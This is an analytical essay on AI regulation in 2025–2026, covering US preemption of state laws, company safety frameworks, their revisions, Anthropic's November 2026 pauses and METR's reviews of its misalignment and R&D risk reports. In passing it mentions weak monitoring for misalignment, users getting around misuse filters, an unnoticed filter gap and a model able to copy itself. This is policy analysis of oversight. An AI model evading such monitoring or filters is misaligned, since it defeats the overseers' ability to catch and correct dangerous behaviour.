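The December 2025 order against state AI laws is meant to replace many rules with one national policy. It created the task force that challenges these laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and called on the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Kell (2025), in *Businesses face a confusing patchwork of AI policy and rules*, counted dozens of state measures that businesses would have to sort through in 2026.

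But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Developers still have to comply until a court blocks the law or Congress overrides it. If the legal challenge fails, the state may penalise violations committed in the meantime.

Suppose three states each have a law that costs a developer $2 million a year. The developer can budget $6 million. If the federal government then sues all three states, with an even chance of winning each case separately, the expected cost falls to $3 million. The lawsuits reduce the expected number of laws, but the developer can no longer predict whether it will face none, one, two or all three.

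This doubt probably matters little to the largest developers. A company with more than $500 million in revenue is unlikely to delay a model over a few million dollars, and California and New York now have similar requirements. Fuchs and colleagues found that doubt about a rule had no detectable effect in the EU carbon market while the rule was cheap to follow. Smaller companies have more to lose. *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order invites delay and forum shopping, in which companies look for the friendliest court, and that this favours firms with large legal teams.

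A national law could settle the matter, but the administration's March 2026 policy framework did not provide one. *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes the framework as a four-page document that recommends legislation but does not itself override any state law. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that the fight over state laws could prevent Congress from passing rules with wider support.

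If Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, developers would have fewer rules but not necessarily more certainty. They would still face lawsuits under older laws, and courts might disagree about how those laws apply to AI, as they did with CompuServe and Prodigy in the 1990s. The government could also intervene again, as it did in June.

### The companies' proposals

By mid-July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that all three want independent testing before release. They also want a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous.

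Amodei and Hassabis disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with an unsafe aircraft. Hassabis proposes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and a government agency supervises. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that, under his plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, models would have to pass the review to be released in the United States. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan.

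These proposals are stricter than the written federal rules of the time, which is some evidence that developers will accept stricter rules in return for predictability. But the companies had just learned that the alternative might be a sudden shutdown, and a 30-day review is lenient by comparison. The companies may also have expected stricter laws and wanted to influence them.

Rules can also protect the companies that help write them, because fixed costs such as testing each model take up a much larger share of a newcomer's revenue. California's revenue threshold exempts small developers from most of the state's requirements, but it would also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that an industry-funded body would have conflicts of interest like those of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid for the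 ratings of securities they issued. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler likewise wants public oversight to ensure that developers act in the public interest.

Detailed rules may also go out of date quickly. Thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ calculations are clear, because a developer can work out before training whether a model will exceed them, but they are only a rough guide to danger. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took the same amount of computing to train, yet their safeguards differ so much that Anthropic offered one to the public and the other only to selected partners. The Council on Foreign Relations says that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate based on one test is of limited use when the system keeps changing.

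Waiting for better tests is also risky. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that if a serious AI-enabled cyberattack happens before the government has an orderly process, it will improvise one under pressure and probably overreach. The government shut down Fable 5 less than three weeks after they made that argument, although no such attack had taken place.

Lawmakers could reduce this risk without setting every test in advance. A statute could limit a review to 30 days, require officials to give written reasons for blocking a model, and let the developer appeal. Technical staff could update the tests on published dates. A developer still wouldn't know whether its next model would pass, but it would know how long the decision would take and what it could do if officials blocked the model.

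## AI companies' own safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers also write rules for themselves in safety frameworks, which they can adopt without waiting for Congress. If a company reliably followed its framework, customers and investors could predict what would delay its next model and which requests its filters would block. But a company can usually rewrite its framework much faster than a legislature can amend a law.

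### From capability to safeguard

Under these frameworks, a company describes a dangerous capability in advance, tests its models for it, and adds safeguards when a model has it or comes close. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models that could, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, vetting of customers who need exemptions, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft. Staff write up the remaining risk, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to go ahead.

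OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and sets two capability levels for each. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must put adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while developing such a model, and must halt development until it has specified them.

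The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". A model reaches one of these levels if it could fully automate the work of any team of Google's AI researchers at about the same cost. The company's tests are meant to give a warning before a model reaches such a level. Before the company publicly launches a model that has reached a level, staff have to argue in writing that they have reduced the risk enough.

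None of the three companies commits to a public test score that would trigger a safeguard. The criterion of whether a model gives a novice "significant" help is more closely tied to risk than the computing threshold in California's law. But applying it takes judgement, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

| | Clarity of thresholds | Strictness of safeguards | Ease of change |
|---|---|---|---|
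| Anthropic | Moderate: detailed definitions, no fixed tests | Moderate: firm on existing filters, looser on future dangers | Easy: the board approves, with no notice period |
| OpenAI | Moderate: two defined levels for each danger | High on paper, but the company judges what is adequate | Easy: it may also adjust to what rivals do |
| Google DeepMind | Moderate: defined levels, but broad wording | Moderate: a written safety argument, which the company judges | Easy: it expects to keep revising the policy |

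The frameworks also cover different dangers. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although fear of cyberattacks led the government to act against Fable 5 in June. Studying the policy would not have warned customers of that shutdown.

### Revisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its first safety policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. The company dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

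The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, but Anthropic's are weaker.

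The same rewrite that loosened the promise to stop also added promises to disclose more. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some cases, have outsiders review it. But the rewrite made the safeguards for future dangers vaguer, replacing lists of requirements with a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

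Some smaller revisions came shortly before the revised rules were first applied. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic decided that its next level of security did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. It reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the filters. That reasoning may well be right, but anyone relying on the old wording had eight days to notice the change before Anthropic applied that level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

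OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk, but the company stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. So to predict OpenAI's safeguards, a customer now has to predict its competitors' safeguards as well. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible, but argued that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't stated how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

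By July 2026, Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions, five of them since February. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, whereas the EU gave firms two years' notice of the GDPR. Most revisions are minor, but if each of the eight had a 5% chance of weakening a particular promise, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

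The law makes the promises in these frameworks only a little firmer. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, but Anthropic and OpenAI address that law in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) notes that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Those practices are probably the easiest to drop.

### Defining a doubling

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research mattered most in late 2026. A company reaches it if it builds models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automated research is plausibly a major cause.

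Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing each year and use it three times as efficiently, which multiplies their effective computing by 9. Two years of that multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold increase in one year. The rate to be doubled is the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

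Anthropic has clarified this threshold twice. Readers could have taken the February version to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company ruled that out, which matters because doubling research work doesn't necessarily double progress. In July it ruled out cases where AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut yearly progress from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI tools kept it at 9-fold. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress compared with not having them, since two years of 3-fold progress also make 9-fold, but Anthropic wouldn't count this because progress hadn't sped up.

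Both changes made the threshold clearer, but also more lenient because it became harder to reach. In its log of revisions, last updated in May, Anthropic (2026) says the April change did not significantly affect the policy's substance, though it mentions "some substantive changes" in the policy's own changelog.

### Anthropic in November 2026

Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, described this as activating part of the company's safety framework just before its share sale.

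On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend, and security against theft. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

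| Step | What the written policy provided | Could an outsider have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring the threshold met | Expected acceleration is enough | Partly |
| Delaying pretraining by at least six weeks | A delay is compulsory in two situations and allowed in any | No |
| Pausing general release | Anthropic will maintain or improve its filters | Perhaps the reason, but not the timing or length |
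| Waiting 14 days before using new models for research | Nothing specific | No |
| Getting an outside review of the next risk report | Compulsory once the threshold is met, if the public version leaves out important evidence | Yes |

The declaration was partly predictable. Five days earlier METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold. But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up, so an investor could have guessed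 that the threshold was close but couldn't have checked.

The pretraining delay was much harder to foresee. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents it as a voluntary first step towards rules that Amodei wants Congress to pass. Neither of the two situations in which the policy requires a delay obviously applied. Amodei wrote that leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no rival was close behind.

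Even the published safety goals were a poor guide to whether the next release was on course. Anthropic aimed, by January 2027, to be at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as the outsiders it pays to look for them. It met that goal on 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, but by the end of November it had paused general releases because its misuse filters weren't good enough.

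These decisions were stricter than the policy required. An investor who relied on the policy would have expected faster releases, and would have learned otherwise from an essay published 11 days after the shares began trading. Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December but still listed the July version as current, so the new steps were not yet part of the written policy.

Outsiders also couldn't easily tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause.

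Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause covers new models. Customers happy with an existing model therefore lost little, but the pause was a problem for any company planning a product around the next one. Suppose each month's delay would cost such a company $50,000, and it could spend $100,000 now to make the product work with a rival's model instead. If it expects a pause to last three months and cost $150,000, the backup is worth buying only if the chance of a pause is above two thirds. If the framework capped any pause at six weeks, the company could lose at most $75,000 and wouldn't need the backup. However, a cap would be a poor fit for a safety policy, because the developer might need longer to fix a dangerous model.

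### What METR could check

Outside reviews could make a framework more predictable by showing whether the company follows it. In October 2026, METR published a review of the misalignment part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in that report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public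 version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

If the risk is low only because the models are limited, Anthropic will need better safeguards as the models improve. Readers of the October review might therefore have been less surprised by November's delay than people who had read only the policy.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The publication of such a critical review suggests that the veto did little harm in this case. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February report, also judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

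The terms have since improved. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis. METR's November assessment shows that Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. The last objection is the most serious for anyone who wants certainty, because METR can report that Anthropic has broken a promise but can't make the company keep one.

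A company can also break a promise without realising it. The same August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse, which the company hadn't noticed earlier. Anyone who assumed the filters worked as described would have been wrong during that time, however clear the policy was.

### Flexible rules and young science

The best argument for letting companies revise their frameworks is that some early rules were mistakes. Anthropic's first policy would have required stronger safeguards for any model that reached a certain ability to copy itself and survive on its own. The company later decided that models at that level didn't need them. If the rule had been binding, Anthropic would have had to add safeguards that brought little benefit.

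Fixed schedules also caused trouble. Anthropic promised to test its models every three months, and once finished three days late. It then extended the interval to six months because, it said, the old deadline had pushed staff to run tests often instead of improving them. Tests can also become less informative as models improve. By August 2026, Anthropic's models scored so highly on its best research tasks that the results could no longer show how close the models were to the threshold. A rule tying a company to those tests would have been clear, but the tests would have measured very little.

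But a developer can use the same freedom to drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and outsiders know this. Anthropic says it will try to avoid weakening its published goals simply because it can't meet them, but Anthropic itself decides whether that was the reason. Customers therefore have to judge the company's character and finances as well as read its policy. A published promise may still give them some assurance, because a company that publicly breaks its word can lose staff and customers. Amodei thinks this pressure is strong. He says rivals become much more interested in a safety practice after a few recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic.

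Developers could give up some of this freedom and still change their tests. A developer could tighten safeguards at once but promise in its customer contracts to give 90 days' notice before loosening one. Customers could then sue if it broke the promise. They still wouldn't know when the next model would arrive, but they would know that the safeguards they had checked would stay in place for at least three months.

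### What a study of adoption would need

No study has yet measured whether safety frameworks affect how many businesses use AI. Comparing developers before and after they revise their frameworks wouldn't settle the question, because there are only a handful of developers and each releases new models every few months. If sales rose after a company clarified its policy, the new models would be the more likely cause.

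An experiment with real customers would work better. A developer could randomly assign new business customers to contracts that differ in two ways. Half would get a promise that the filters won't change for a year without 90 days' notice, and the other half would get the usual terms. Separately, half would get stricter filters and half lighter ones, both within the range the developer considers safe. Researchers would count how many customers in each group were using the model in their daily work six months later.

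Because the two differences are independent, the researchers could test both on the same customers. They would need about 2,200 customers in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in use from 20% to 25%. The sample should include plenty of banks and hospitals, which have to show their regulators that they chose a supplier carefully and may be the customers most likely to read a safety framework before they buy.
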